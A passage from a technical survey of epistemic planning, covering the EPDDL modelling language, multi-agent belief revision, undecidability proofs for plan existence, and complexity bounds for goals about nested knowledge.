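The same calculation gives B the odd belief that C is looking at an open box but thinks it is closed. The planner sorts the agents once, according to the facts in the actual world, and uses that sorting in every other world too. C is oblivious in the actual world, so C is also oblivious in the worlds B considers possible. But B did not notice A distracting C, so he believes that C is still looking at the box, and one would expect him to conclude that C saw A open it and peek. If A's goal had also required B to believe that C noticed nothing, the planner would report success for the wrong reason. *Action Language mA∗ with Higher-Order Action Observability* (Buckingham, Scheutz and colleagues, 2024) gives the language a new semantics in which observability can vary from agent to agent.

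### EPDDL

Epistemic planners have mostly used their own input languages, and some have had none, which makes them hard to compare. In January 2026 Burigana and Fabiano published EPDDL as a common language, and the 2026 planning competition adopted it for its epistemic track. EPDDL's syntax follows PDDL, the standard input language of classical planners.

An action in EPDDL is an abstract event model. Its arrows belong to observability types, such as "full" or "oblivious", instead of to agents. For each agent $i$ and type $t$ there is a condition under which $i$ has type $t$, and in any state exactly one of an agent's conditions must hold. If $type(i)$ is the type that agent $i$ has in the current state, the product update changes in one place only:

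$$(w, e)\, R'_i\, (v, f) \text{ if and only if } w R_i v \text{ and } e\, Q_{type(i)}\, f.$$

The peek looks like this, without the declarations that a complete file needs:

```
(:action-type watched-sensing
  :events (?first ?second ?none)
  :observability-types (Full Partial Oblivious)
  :relations (Full (:forall (?x - event) (?x ?x))
              Partial (:and (?first ?first) (?first ?second)
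                            (?second ?first) (?second ?second)
                            (?none ?none))
              Oblivious (:forall (?x - event) (?x ?none)))
  :designated (?first ?second))

(:event sees-heads
  :parameters (?i - agent)
  :precondition (and (opened) (looking ?i) (not (tail))))
(:event sees-tails
  :parameters (?i - agent)
  :precondition (and (opened) (looking ?i) (tail)))
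(:event nil)

(:action peek
  :parameters (?i - agent)
  :action-type (watched-sensing (sees-heads ?i) (sees-tails ?i) (nil))
  :observability-conditions (:and
    (?i Full)
    (:forall (?j - agent | (/= ?i ?j))
      (?j if (looking ?j) Partial else Oblivious))))
```

The first block defines a reusable kind of action and mentions neither coins nor agents:

- `:events` names three placeholders, for the two possible outcomes and for nothing happening.
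- `:observability-types` lists the three kinds of observer.
- `:relations` gives the arrows for each kind. Full observers have only loops, so they can tell all the events apart. Partial observers have arrows between the two outcomes in both directions. For oblivious agents every arrow leads to `?none`.
- `:designated` marks both outcomes as possible actual events. The side of the coin decides between them.

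The second block describes the events. An agent can see heads only if the box is open, she is looking and the coin is not tails up. The event `nil` has no precondition and no effects. The last block fills the three placeholders with these events and assigns a type to each agent. The agent who peeks is a full observer, and every other agent `?j` is a partial observer if looking and oblivious if not.

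Burigana and Fabiano's guide includes a ready-made type with the same three kinds of observer, but it would not work here. It gives partial observers arrows between all three events, including the null event. B would therefore consider it possible that A had not peeked, and would not learn that A knows.

EPDDL lets the players in the consecutive numbers puzzle say "I don't know your number", which they could not do in Baral and colleagues' language because agents there can announce only facts. EPDDL also lets modellers define observability types beyond the usual three, such as one for an agent who wrongly believes she is a full observer, and allow partial observers of actions that change the world. An agent's type may depend on what agents believe as well as on facts. Modellers can also set a problem from one agent's point of view, instead of an outside observer's, by designating several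 worlds.

Abstract actions are easier to write than event models but no more expressive. Burigana and Fabiano prove that in any given state, an abstract action has the same result as some ordinary event model. Their update also sorts the agents once per state, so B's odd belief about C would appear in EPDDL too.

The initial state can be written out world by world or, more briefly, as a list of formulas. For the coin, the list would include common knowledge that the box is closed and that A does not know which side is up. The short form works only if no two worlds contain the same facts. It can describe the two worlds at the start of the example, but not the four-world state that first satisfied A's goal, where $w_1$ and $w_3$ differ only in what A knows.

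Few planners can handle everything in EPDDL, so each problem file declares the features it needs. By default, a problem can use only public announcements and conditions that are conjunctions of facts. Collections of action types, called libraries, can also define the fragment of the language that a planner accepts.

### Observations that contradict a belief

Observability conditions determine what an agent notices, but what she notices may contradict her beliefs. Suppose C wrongly believes that the coin lies tails up, and then looks into the open box and sees heads. All her arrows lead to worlds with tails, where the event of seeing heads cannot occur. Product update cannot bring back a world that she has wrongly ruled out, so C has no arrows left and "believes" every formula, as she did after the truthful announcement that A knows the side.

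The problem can arise in A's plan even if no one is wrong about the coin. Suppose B is not looking at the start, and A distracts C, opens the box and only then signals B. B still believes the box is closed, because he did not see A open it and no action description lets an agent see that a lid is open by looking at it. When A peeks, B is a partial observer. Both outcomes of a peek require an open box, but the box is closed in every world B considers possible, so he is left with no arrows. He now "believes" everything, including that A knows which side of the coin is up. The goal formula is therefore true, and a planner that checks only the formula will accept this plan.

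Baral and colleagues guarantee the intended effects of sensing only in states where, in every world, no observing agent already has a belief about the sensed fact. This condition excludes harmless cases, such as B peeking after A while A watches, but it does not exclude the plan above, where the false belief is about the lid, not the coin.

Repairing such beliefs is the subject of belief revision, the study of how someone should change her beliefs to accept new information without contradiction and without giving up more than necessary. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson proposed postulates that any rational revision should satisfy, and later work added postulates for several revisions in a row. Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems*, adapt these single-agent postulates to epistemic states with several agents,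 for the case where one agent revises her beliefs to include a fact $φ$. The revision must leave her believing $φ$, and it must not make any agent's consistent beliefs inconsistent. If $φ$ does not contradict her earlier beliefs, her new beliefs about facts must be exactly what follows from the old ones together with $φ$.

They examine three ways of revising a state:

| Method | If $φ$ contradicts the agent's beliefs | Postulates for one revision | Postulates for successive revisions |
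|---|---|---|---|
| Full meet | discard all agents' beliefs and start again from $φ$ | all | three of five |
| Filter or rewrite | change the facts in each world she considers possible so that $φ$ is true | all | one always, four under extra conditions |
| Always rewrite | the same, and also when there is no contradiction | all, according to their theorem | all, according to their theorem |

Full meet revision satisfies all the postulates for a single revision, but it discards too many beliefs to be useful for planning. If C learned that the coin lies heads up after believing the opposite, A and B would forget that the box is open. The other two methods use event models and don't change the other agents' beliefs about facts. They keep C from ending up with no possible worlds by changing tails to heads in the worlds C already considers possible, rather than looking for one where the coin already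 lies heads up.

The theorem about the third method, which assumes that the rule for rewriting a single world satisfies the classical postulates, looks too strong. Suppose an agent doesn't know which side of a coin is up or whether a lamp is on, but believes that the lamp is on exactly when the coin lies heads up. She considers two worlds possible, heads with the lamp on and tails with it off. If she learns that the coin lies heads up, she should conclude that the lamp is on. The third method turns the tails world into one with heads and the lamp off, which leaves her unsure whether the lamp is on. This violates the requirement that applies when new information doesn't contradict earlier beliefs. The second method gets this case right, because it rewrites worlds only when the new information contradicts earlier beliefs and otherwise removes those where $φ$ is false.

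The postulates concern only beliefs about facts, which is a larger gap for epistemic planning. In both event-model methods, the agent's arrows from her revised worlds lead back to copies of her old ones, so after C's correction, she believes that the coin lies heads up but also believes that she believes it lies tails up. No postulate forbids this. Thielscher and Son leave postulates for nested beliefs to future work, and Son, in *Recent Improvements to mA∗*, treats false beliefs about other agents' beliefs as a separate problem from false beliefs about facts. A's goal in the coin example concerns what B and C believe about A's beliefs, so a revision method could satisfy all the postulates and still give a planner the wrong answer about whether A has reached her goal.

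## Why can no algorithm decide in general whether a plan exists?

An algorithm for the plan existence problem must also detect when no sequence of actions reaches the goal, which a search alone may never do. Whether such an algorithm exists depends on what the actions' preconditions and postconditions are allowed to refer to.

### Sorting tasks by modal depth

Bolander and colleagues classify planning tasks by the modal depth of their preconditions and postconditions. The class $T(m, n)$ contains the tasks whose preconditions have depth at most $m$ and whose postconditions have depth at most $n$, with $n = -1$ if the actions change no facts. The depth of the goal does not affect the classification.

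The coordinated attack problem belongs to $T(0, 0)$, because only facts determine whether the messenger can set out and where he ends up. The consecutive numbers puzzle belongs to $T(1, -1)$, because "I know your number" has a precondition of depth 1 and changes no facts. The coin in the box belongs to $T(0, 0)$ if an agent can peek whenever the box is open and she is looking at it. Baral and colleagues also require her to believe both conditions, which is a precondition of depth 1 and moves the problem into $T(1, 0)$.

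| | No postconditions ($n = -1$) | Postconditions about facts ($n = 0$) | Postconditions about knowledge ($n ≥ 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconditions about facts ($m = 0$) | decidable | decidable | undecidable |
| Preconditions of depth 1 | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Preconditions of depth 2 or more | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

Each class contains the classes above it and to its left, so an algorithm for one class would also work for those. Bolander and colleagues also prove that an algorithm for either $T(0, 1)$ or $T(1, 0)$ would yield one for every class in the table.

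The first of these records knowledge as facts. Suppose an action has the precondition $K_a K_b p$. We add a new fact $q$ to stand for $K_b p$ and another, $r$, for $K_a K_b p$. A public helper action makes $q$ true in exactly the worlds where $K_b p$ holds, and a second makes $r$ true in exactly the worlds where $K_a q$ holds. The original action's precondition can then be $r$, a plain fact. A few more facts force the planner to apply the helpers in the right order. Every precondition is now about facts, and every postcondition has depth at most 1. For $T(1, 0)$, the translation instead moves knowledge out of the postconditions. A helper action has separate events for the cases where a formula is true and where it is false, and records the result as a fact.

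If actions can change facts, conditions deeper than 1 add nothing to what a planning task can express. Without postconditions, actions cannot record the answers, so researchers had to settle the first column of the table one depth at a time. In 2020, $T(1, -1)$ was the only class still open.

### How a planning task can imitate a computer

The undecidability proofs build on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually stops. If such an algorithm existed, a program could run the algorithm on its own text and then do the opposite of the answer, making the answer wrong.

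To carry this over to planning, we need to translate every program into a planning task that has a plan exactly when the program stops. An algorithm for plan existence would then solve the halting problem. Epistemic states can store the program's memory, however large it grows, because their size has no upper limit, as in the generals' growing chain of worlds. The actions carry out the program's steps, and the goal formula becomes true when the program stops.

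Bolander and Andersen gave the first proof of this kind, using Turing machines, in which a head moves along a tape and rewrites one cell at a time. According to *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning* (Aucher and Bolander, 2013), that proof needed three agents and actions that change facts, for example to write a symbol in a cell.

### A chain of worlds as memory

In *Small Undecidable Problems in Epistemic Planning*, Lê Cong, Pinchinat and Schwarzentruber (2018) found a much smaller undecidable case by replacing the Turing machine with a cellular automaton, an endless row of cells that each contain one symbol from a finite alphabet. At every step, a fixed rule determines each cell's new symbol from its current symbol and those of its two neighbours. The automaton has no moving head and updates all its cells at once, just as the product update applies the same conditions in every world at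 once.

Some cellular automata are universal, meaning they can carry out any computation. In 1968 Alvy Ray Smith showed that an automaton with $m + 2n$ symbols can imitate any Turing machine with $m$ symbols and $n$ states. Marvin Minsky had already designed a universal Turing machine with 4 symbols and 7 states, so $4 + 2 · 7 = 18$ symbols are enough for a universal automaton. In this automaton, all but finitely many cells are blank at any time, and a certain pattern of symbols appears when the computation ends. No algorithm can decide from the starting symbols whether the pattern will ever appear.

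Lê Cong and colleagues represent each cell by a possible world. The worlds form a chain numbered from $-n$ to $n$, where $n$ is odd and world 0 is the actual one. Agent $a$ cannot tell world 0 from world 1, agent $b$ cannot tell 1 from 2, $a$ cannot tell 2 from 3, and so on, with the same alternation to the left of 0. Each agent's indistinguishability relation is an equivalence relation, so the model represents knowledge in the sense of S5. In world 0, $a$ considers it possible that $b$ considers it possible that $a$ considers it possible that the facts are as cell 3 encodes them. Five facts are enough to encode 18 symbols, because they have $2^5 = 32$ combinations of truth values.

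A sixth fact, $♥$, is true in the even-numbered worlds and makes it possible to tell left from right. The formula $\hat{K}_a φ$ means that $a$ considers $φ$ possible. In an even world, $a$ considers only that world and its right neighbour possible. There, $\hat{K}_a(¬♥ ∧ p)$ holds exactly when $p$ is true in the right neighbour, because $¬♥$ excludes the even world itself. Replacing $a$ with $b$ tests whether $p$ is true in the left neighbour. In an odd world, the agents swap roles and $♥$ replaces $¬♥$. A formula of depth 1 is therefore enough to test what a neighbouring cell contains.

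Rule 110, an automaton with only the symbols 0 and 1, is simple enough to follow by hand. A cell becomes 0 if the left neighbour, the cell itself and the right neighbour contain 000, 100 or 111, and otherwise it becomes 1. One fact $p$, for "this cell contains 1", encodes the symbol. Starting from a single 1, the first step looks like this:

| World | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
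| Is $♥$ true? | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Who cannot tell it from its right neighbour | $b$ | $a$ | $b$ | $a$ | $b$ | $a$ | |
| Symbol before | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Symbol after | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In world −1, $\hat{K}_b(♥ ∧ p)$ holds because $b$ considers world 0 possible, so the right neighbour contains 1. $\hat{K}_a(♥ ∧ p)$ is false, so the left neighbour contains 0. The cell and its neighbours contain 001, and $p$ becomes true.

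The action $F$, which carries out a step, has seven events that also form a chain. The middle event applies in every world except the two at the ends, and its postconditions compute the new symbols. Preconditions of depth 1 can single out the end worlds, because at the left end $a$ considers no world with $♥$ possible, and at the right end $b$ considers no such world possible. Three of the other six events apply at each end, and the update turns each end world into three blank ones. The chain therefore grows by four worlds at every step. It has to grow because the written part of the row can spread by one cell in each direction.

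The goal is that the final pattern starts at the actual world. This means that the actual world has the first symbol, one agent considers a world with the second symbol possible, in that world the other agent considers a world with the third symbol possible, and so on. Since the pattern may appear far from the actual world, two more actions shift all the symbols one cell to the left or to the right. The order of steps and shifts doesn't affect the result, so a plan exists if and only if the automaton eventually produces the pattern.

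Whether a plan exists is undecidable even with only two agents, three actions and six facts. The actions and the goal are the same for every computation, and only the initial state varies. Writing a planner for a single domain, with its actions and goal known in advance, therefore does not avoid undecidability.

If the goal may include common knowledge, Lê Cong and colleagues don't need the shifts. The goal becomes that the absence of the pattern is not common knowledge, which is true if the pattern appears anywhere in the chain. $F$ is then the only action, so the planner chooses only how many times to repeat it. Still, no algorithm can decide whether some number of repetitions achieves the goal.

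A variant of the proof shows that the state's growth matters only because it supplies memory. If the initial state is an infinite chain regular enough to have a finite description, a single public action that applies Rule 110 is enough to make the problem undecidable, with the facts $p$ and $♥$ and a goal about common knowledge. With a finite initial state and only public actions, the problem is decidable.

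In the main proof, $F$ has both preconditions and postconditions of depth 1, so the task is in $T(1, 1)$. Tasks in this class can be translated into $T(1, 0)$ and $T(0, 1)$, so those classes are undecidable too, though the translated tasks have more actions and facts.

### Computing without changing facts

Aucher and Bolander showed that no algorithm can decide in general whether a plan exists, even when actions can't write symbols. Their proof uses a two-counter machine, which has no symbols to write. The machine has a list of numbered instructions and two counters, each holding a natural number. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, jump to another instruction, or check whether a counter is 0, jumping if it is and subtracting 1 if it isn't. The last instruction is to stop. Minsky proved that no algorithm can decide whether such a machine ever stops.

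The length of a chain of worlds can represent a number. In the version for one agent with an unrestricted accessibility relation, three chains start from the actual world, one for each of the two counters and one for the number of the current instruction. An action adds 1 by turning the second-to-last world of a chain into two worlds, and subtracts 1 by removing the last world, without changing the facts in any world.

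In this version, a chain ends in a world where the agent considers no world possible. This cannot happen with knowledge, because an agent always considers the actual world possible. For two agents with S5 knowledge, Aucher and Bolander therefore replace each world of a chain with three worlds linked by the two agents' relations, and adapt the actions to match.

Their preconditions have no fixed depth, because an action can identify the next instruction only by measuring the length of the instruction chain, and longer programs require deeper formulas. Charrier, Maubert and Schwarzentruber (2016) reduced the depth to 2 in *On the Impact of Modal Depth in Epistemic Planning*. In Bolander and colleagues' account of the proof, the chain is replaced by one labelled world for each instruction, and the current instruction is the one whose world has an arrow to another world. A formula of depth 2,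 "the agent considers it possible that she considers nothing possible", is enough to identify it in a program of any length.

### The last open case

If preconditions have depth 1 and there are no postconditions, an action cannot change any facts, and whether it can occur in a world depends only on the facts there and in the worlds an agent considers possible from there. Bolander and colleagues suspected that their method for proving $T(0, 0)$ decidable would fail in this case, but they had no proof either way.

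They did find that $T(0, 0)$ becomes undecidable when combined with public announcements of depth 1, which by themselves are also decidable. Together, the two kinds of action can imitate an action with the precondition $K_a p$ by guessing and checking. First, an action makes two copies of every world, one where a new fact $q$ is true and one where it is false. Then someone announces that $q$ is true exactly if $K_a p$ is. The announcement removes every copy with the wrong value, so $q$ now records in each world whether $a$ knows $p$, and the imitated action can have $q$ as its precondition. Since the guessing step changes facts, this did not settle whether $T(1, -1)$ is decidable.

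Achilleos settled it in April 2026 with a puzzle that Emil Post published in 1946 and that is itself undecidable. The puzzle has a finite set of blocks, each with one string of 0s and 1s on top and another below. The question is whether one can put blocks in a row, using each as often as one likes, so that the top and the bottom form the same string. Suppose there are two blocks:

- Block 1 has 0 on top and 01 below.
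- Block 2 has 10 on top and 0 below.

Block 1 followed by block 2 is a match, because both rows form 010.

In the planning task, two paths of worlds start from the actual world, one for the top string and one for the bottom string. A successful plan first adds blocks and then removes symbols from the end of both paths until nothing is left:

| Action | Top path | Bottom path |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | empty | empty |
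| Add block 1 | 0 | 01 |
| Add block 2 | 010 | 010 |
| Begin the second stage | 010 | 010 |
| Remove 0 | 01 | 01 |
| Remove 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove 0 | empty | empty |

Since no action can write a 0 or a 1, each path ends in a supply of worlds, some with the fact 0 and some with the fact 1, connected by arrows in every order. The action that adds a block has one event for each of the block's symbols and one for the supply. The update copies the required worlds from the supply, puts the copies in a row at the end of the path and attaches a new copy of the supply after them. The state can grow because one world in the supply can take part in several of these events.

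The actions also need to identify the end of a path with formulas of depth 1, so Achilleos adds marker worlds. The last world before the supply has an arrow to a marker for the end of the path but none to a marker for the supply, so a formula about what the agent considers possible there can identify it.

The action that begins the second stage removes both supplies and a marker that is required for adding blocks. No later action can restore the marker. As long as actions don't change facts, an agent who knows that a fact is false will continue to know it, because updates can only copy or remove the worlds she considers possible. A planner therefore cannot return to adding blocks once it has started removing symbols.

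"Remove 0" deletes the last world of each path if both of those worlds contain 0. If one of them doesn't, that world remains and loses its arrow to a marker for "not failed", and no later removal can undo this. With the blocks in the opposite order, the top path contains 100 and the bottom path 001, so one of the paths fails whichever symbol the planner tries to remove first. The goal, which has depth 2, is that both paths are empty, neither has failed and the planner has added at least one block. The plans that achieve it correspond exactly to the matches in Post's puzzle.

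This first version has one agent with no restrictions on her relation, which Achilleos considers unrealistic but good for showing how the method works. The result for other kinds of agents is as follows:

| Agents | Properties of the relations | Plan existence | What changes in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | none required | undecidable | |
| One | reflexive and symmetric | undecidable | two separators after each symbol give the path a direction |
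| One | reflexive and transitive (S4) | undecidable | the supply comes before the symbols instead of after them |
| One | negative introspection, as in S5 and KD45 | NP-complete | the proof fails, because actions can only shrink the state |
| Two or more | any of the above, including S5 | undecidable | two agents alternate along the paths, with a separator after each symbol |

For a single agent, negative introspection (knowing what one doesn't know) makes plan existence decidable because it reduces her knowledge to a set of possible worlds, and chains of "she considers it possible that she considers it possible" never lead outside that set. Aucher and Bolander had found that decidability depends on negative introspection in the same way when actions have preconditions of any depth. With two agents, negative introspection no longer guarantees decidability, because chains of "$a$ considers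 it possible that $b$ considers it possible" can lead to a new world at every step.

Achilleos's proof uses the same initial state and goal for every set of blocks and varies only the actions that add blocks. The proof by Lê Cong and colleagues keeps the actions and the goal fixed and varies the initial state. Each proof needs just one goal formula, so limiting planners to simpler goals could help only if the limit excluded even goals of depth 2.

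### What undecidability means for planners

Bolander and colleagues trace the difficulty to the combination of states that can grow and actions that depend on what agents know. The generals' chain can grow forever, but the conditions of their actions are only about facts, so the problem is decidable. Separable actions allow at most one possible event in each world, so they never enlarge a state, and the problem stays decidable however deeply their preconditions nest knowledge. Achilleos's proof needs both growing states and dependence on knowledge, since the actions that add blocks are not separable and depend on what an agent considers possible.

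Both occur naturally in stories about secrets. When A opens the box without C noticing, the state grows, and A can peek only if she believes the box is open, so that action depends on her beliefs. The coin problem still isn't hard, even though it belongs to $T(1, 0)$, because a planner that searches through all short plans finds the four steps. Undecidability means that no single algorithm can answer correctly for every task in a class. When a particular task has no plan, someone may still be able to prove this with an argument that fits only that task, as with the generals and common knowledge.

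Modal depth is therefore a crude guide to how hard a task is. The consecutive numbers puzzle is in $T(1, -1)$, the same class as Achilleos's tasks, but its announcements can only remove worlds, so a search soon ends. Achilleos suggests that modal depth may be the wrong measure.

Limiting the length of plans doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose an algorithm could compute, for any task, a number of steps within which a plan must exist if there is one. A planner could then decide whether a plan exists by trying every sequence of actions up to that length. Since no algorithm can decide this in general, no algorithm can compute such a limit. For the three actions of Lê Cong and colleagues, this means that any computable limit is lower than the length of the shortest plan for some initial states. An algorithm can decide whether there is a plan of at most a given length, but if there is none,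 a longer plan may still exist.

The same obstacle arises in checking whether a secret is safe. To guarantee that C never learns that A knows which side of the coin is up, one must show that no sequence of the available actions leads to a state where C knows this, which means showing that a planning task has no solution. Aucher and Bolander conclude that, in formal verification, no algorithm can check in general whether a statement about knowledge remains true no matter how often agents repeat a given set of actions.

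## What does a goal about others' knowledge cost in the decidable cases?

Once a planner has written out an epistemic state in full, it can check a goal in time polynomial in the length of the formula and the size of the state, however deeply the formula nests knowledge. It starts with the innermost parts of the formula and marks the worlds where each part holds. To find out whether $K_a φ$ holds at a world, it follows $a$'s arrows from that world and checks that every world they reach is marked for $φ$. Deep goals take a lot of computation when the states are too large, or too many, to write out. The computation that each extra level of knowledge adds therefore depends on what the actions can do.

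### Conditions about facts only

Yu, Wen and Liu proved in 2013 that plan existence is decidable whenever all preconditions and postconditions are about facts, as in the coordinated attack problem. Aucher, Maubert and Pinchinat gave another proof using finite automata in *Automata Techniques for Epistemic Protocol Synthesis* (2014). A finite automaton reads a sequence of symbols one at a time, moving between a fixed number of positions, and accepts or rejects the sequence depending on the position it ends in.

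Here the sequences are histories. Under the product update, every world in a later state is an initial world followed by a list of events. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the delivery and the capture when the messenger goes to general $b$, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ the same events on the way back. The history $w_1 e_1 f_2$ is the world where $a$ has decided to attack, the messenger reaches $b$, and the enemy catches him on his return. The sequence $w_2 e_1$ is not a history, because a delivery requires $d$.

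To recognise histories, an automaton only needs to keep track of which facts hold. It has a starting position, from which $w_1$ leads to the first row of this table and $w_2$ to the fourth:

| Facts that hold now | Facts after $e_1$ | Facts after $f_1$ | Facts after $e_2$ or $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d, m_a$ | $d, m_b$ | cannot occur | $d$ |
| $d, m_b$ | cannot occur | $d, m_a$ | $d$ |
| $d$ | cannot occur | cannot occur | $d$ |
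| $m_a$ | cannot occur | cannot occur | none |
| none | cannot occur | cannot occur | none |

So six positions are enough to describe the worlds of infinitely many epistemic states. This would not work if a precondition were about knowledge, because the facts alone would no longer determine whether an event can occur.

A second automaton handles the arrows. It reads two histories, $h$ and $h'$, side by side and checks that they have the same length and that the agent considers each symbol of $h'$ possible given the symbol at the same place in $h$. If both conditions hold, the agent at $h$ considers $h'$ possible. For example, general $a$ cannot tell $w_1 e_1$ from $w_1 e_2$ because he cannot tell a delivery from a capture.

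The goal becomes a formula of first-order logic, which can express "for every history" and "there is a history". At a history $h$, the goal $K_a K_b d$ turns into

$$∀h' \big(h R_a h' → ∀h'' (h' R_b h'' → d \text{ holds at } h'')\big).$$

Each part of such a formula corresponds to an operation on automata. For "and", two automata run in parallel. For "there is a history $h'$", an automaton guesses $h'$ symbol by symbol while it reads $h$. For "not", the accepting and rejecting positions swap, which works only for an automaton that doesn't guess. Negating a guessing automaton therefore requires first replacing it with one that tracks all the positions a guess could have led to. The new automaton's positions are sets of old positions, so $N$ positions can become $2^N$.

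In this construction, each set contains the positions an agent considers possible. At the start, general $b$'s set contains "$d, m_a$" and "$m_a$". After $e_1$ it contains only "$d, m_b$", so $b$ knows $d$. An automaton needs sets built from such sets to track what $a$ knows about $b$'s knowledge, and so on for each further level.

The last step keeps only the histories that start in the actual world and continue with actual events (deliveries, in this example). The resulting automaton accepts exactly the plans, so if it accepts nothing, there is no plan. For the goal $K_a K_b d$, it accepts $w_1 e_1 f_1$ and every longer sequence in which the deliveries alternate. Bolander and colleagues note that one can also use the automaton to find a shortest plan or to decide whether there are infinitely many plans. The method does not cover goals about common knowledge, because first-order logic cannot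 express "after any number of arrows".

### One exponential for each level

With $m$ facts, the first automaton has up to $2^m$ positions besides the starting one, and each nested knowledge operator can add another exponential. For a goal of depth $d$, Aucher and colleagues therefore obtain the upper bound $(d+1)$-EXPTIME:

| Depth of the goal | Class | Time bound | Value if $p(n) = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
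| 1 | 2-EXPTIME | $2^{2^{p(n)}}$ | 16 |
| 2 | 3-EXPTIME | $2^{2^{2^{p(n)}}}$ | 65,536 |
| 3 | 4-EXPTIME | $2^{2^{2^{2^{p(n)}}}}$ | a number with 19,729 digits |

If $p(n) = 10$, the number of digits in the bound for depth 2 is itself a 308-digit number. *Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Maubert, Pinchinat and Schwarzentruber, 2019) shows that the same tower applies if an opponent chooses every other action. The tower also appears in *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning*, where the planner's own reasoning has a maximum depth.

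These are upper bounds, and the bound at depth 0 is probably too high. A goal about facts depends only on the actual world, so the task is a classical planning problem and needs only polynomial memory. For greater depths, no matching lower bound seems to be known, and Bolander and colleagues list the case in their overview only as decidable.

The closest lower bound is for the related problem of checking whether a system satisfies a formula about knowledge and time. Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano (2019), in *The Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time*, prove that this problem is complete for $(k-1)$-EXPSPACE, which is defined like $(k-1)$-EXPTIME but limits memory instead of time. The tower of exponentials is therefore unavoidable for this problem. The result doesn't carry over directly to planning, because their hard formulas require conditions about knowledge to hold at every step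 of a run, while a planning goal has to hold only at the end.

The number $k$ in their result counts alternations between different agents rather than the full modal depth. So $K_b K_a p$ counts as 2 but $K_a ¬K_a p$ only as 1, because an agent with S5 knowledge already knows what she does and does not know. The longer journal version, *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (2024), adds that the tower disappears if agents observe every time step, remember everything, and never learn anything as the system runs. This is little help in epistemic planning, where the goal is usually for an agent to learn something.

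The time needed also depends on whether a formula mixes knowledge and ignorance. Cohen and Lomuscio's *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall* shows that a similar checking problem takes at most exponential time in the size of the system for purely positive or purely negative formulas, whatever their depth. The goal $K_a K_b d$ fails if there is an $h'$ and then an $h''$ where $d$ is false. An automaton can guess both together, so one has to remove the guessing only once. Shared knowledge of order 10 therefore needs no taller tower of exponentials than shared knowledge of order 1. In the coin example, A's cautious wish to know that C does not know mixes knowledge and ignorance, so one has to remove the guessing at more than one level.

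### Actions that change no facts

If preconditions refer only to facts and actions change no facts, plan existence is PSPACE-complete, which means it can be solved with polynomial memory and is at least as hard as every other problem that can. Charrier and colleagues proved this, improving on the exponential memory bound in *Complexity Results in Epistemic Planning* by Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber. Achilleos showed that the problem becomes undecidable if preconditions can have depth 1, meaning that they can refer to what agents know about the facts.

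The earlier study has a small example. Two agents, $a$ and $b$, do not know that $p$ is true. The available actions are to tell $a$ privately and to tell $b$ privately, and in each case the other agent suspects nothing. The goal is that both believe $p$ but neither believes that the other does:

$$K_a p \;∧\; K_b p \;∧\; ¬K_a K_b p \;∧\; ¬K_b K_a p.$$

Telling $a$ and then $b$ achieves this, and so does telling $b$ first. Telling either of them twice has no further effect.

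For actions of this kind, order never matters, because an event can occur in a world if the facts there satisfy its precondition, and those facts never change. A plan's outcome therefore depends only on how many times it uses each action.

Repeating an action also eventually stops having any effect on formulas of a given depth. Suppose an action has three events. At depth 0 only facts matter, and a second occurrence of the same event puts no new condition on the facts. If the action takes place four times, one of the three events must occur at least twice in any history an agent considers possible. Leaving out one of those occurrences gives a history with the same facts, so no formula of depth 1 can distinguish four repetitions from three. If the action takes place ten times, one event must occur at least four times, and the fourth occurrence makes no difference at depth 1. The tenth repetition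 therefore has no effect at depth 2.

In general, an action with $s$ events never needs more than $s^d$ repetitions for a goal of depth $d$. The economist Tomasz Sadzik proved this bound in 2006. For $s = 10$, it gives:

| Depth of the goal | Most repetitions of one action | Binary digits needed to write that number | Possible plans with three such actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | $11^3 = 1{,}331$ |
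| 2 | 100 | 7 | $101^3 = 1{,}030{,}301$ |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10 | $1{,}001^3 = 1{,}003{,}003{,}001$ |

Each level multiplies the number of repetitions by ten but lengthens that number by only about three binary digits. A planner can therefore store a candidate plan as a short list of numbers, even if carrying it out would take millions of steps. The state at the end may still be too large to write out. Charrier and colleagues check the goal without building that state. They represent its worlds as lists of counts, which fit in polynomial memory, though the search can still take exponential time.

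Sadzik's bound is often higher than necessary because it assumes that an agent may consider every event possible after every other event. Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber instead count the paths that the arrows of an event model allow. If the arrows form a tree, no action needs more repetitions than the tree has leaves, whatever the depth of the goal. If they form a single chain, no action needs to occur more than once, and the problem is only NP-complete.

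For trees, the problem remains PSPACE-complete because the plan is hard to check. The proof translates formulas such as "for every $x$ there is a $y$ such that …", where the variables are true or false and deciding whether the whole formula is true is PSPACE-complete. There is one action for each variable, and together the actions create a branch for every combination of truth values. In the goal, "the agent knows" stands for "for every" and "the agent considers it possible" stands for "there is", so the goal becomes more deeply nested with every variable. The only candidate plan uses each action once, so all the difficulty lies in checking whether that plan achieves the goal.

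### Actions that cannot enlarge the state

Separable actions allow at most one event in each world, so they never add worlds. A planner can therefore always write out the current state and check the goal directly. A more deeply nested goal adds only the time needed to evaluate a longer formula.

If separable actions change no facts, plan existence is NP-complete. It is in NP because a plan needs no more steps than there are worlds and arrows to remove, so a computer can quickly carry out a proposed plan and check the result. It is NP-hard because planning can express the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of truth values makes a formula true. Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber give an agent one possible world for each variable $x_i$ and make the fact $p_i$ true only in that world. A public announcement that $p_i$ is false removes that world. The goal is the formula with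 each $x_i$ replaced by "the agent considers $p_i$ possible."

For the formula $(x_1 ∨ x_2) ∧ ¬x_1$, the plan is to announce that $p_1$ is false and say nothing about $p_2$, which corresponds to making $x_1$ false and $x_2$ true. The translation needs only one agent and a goal of depth 1, so the difficulty here does not come from nested knowledge.

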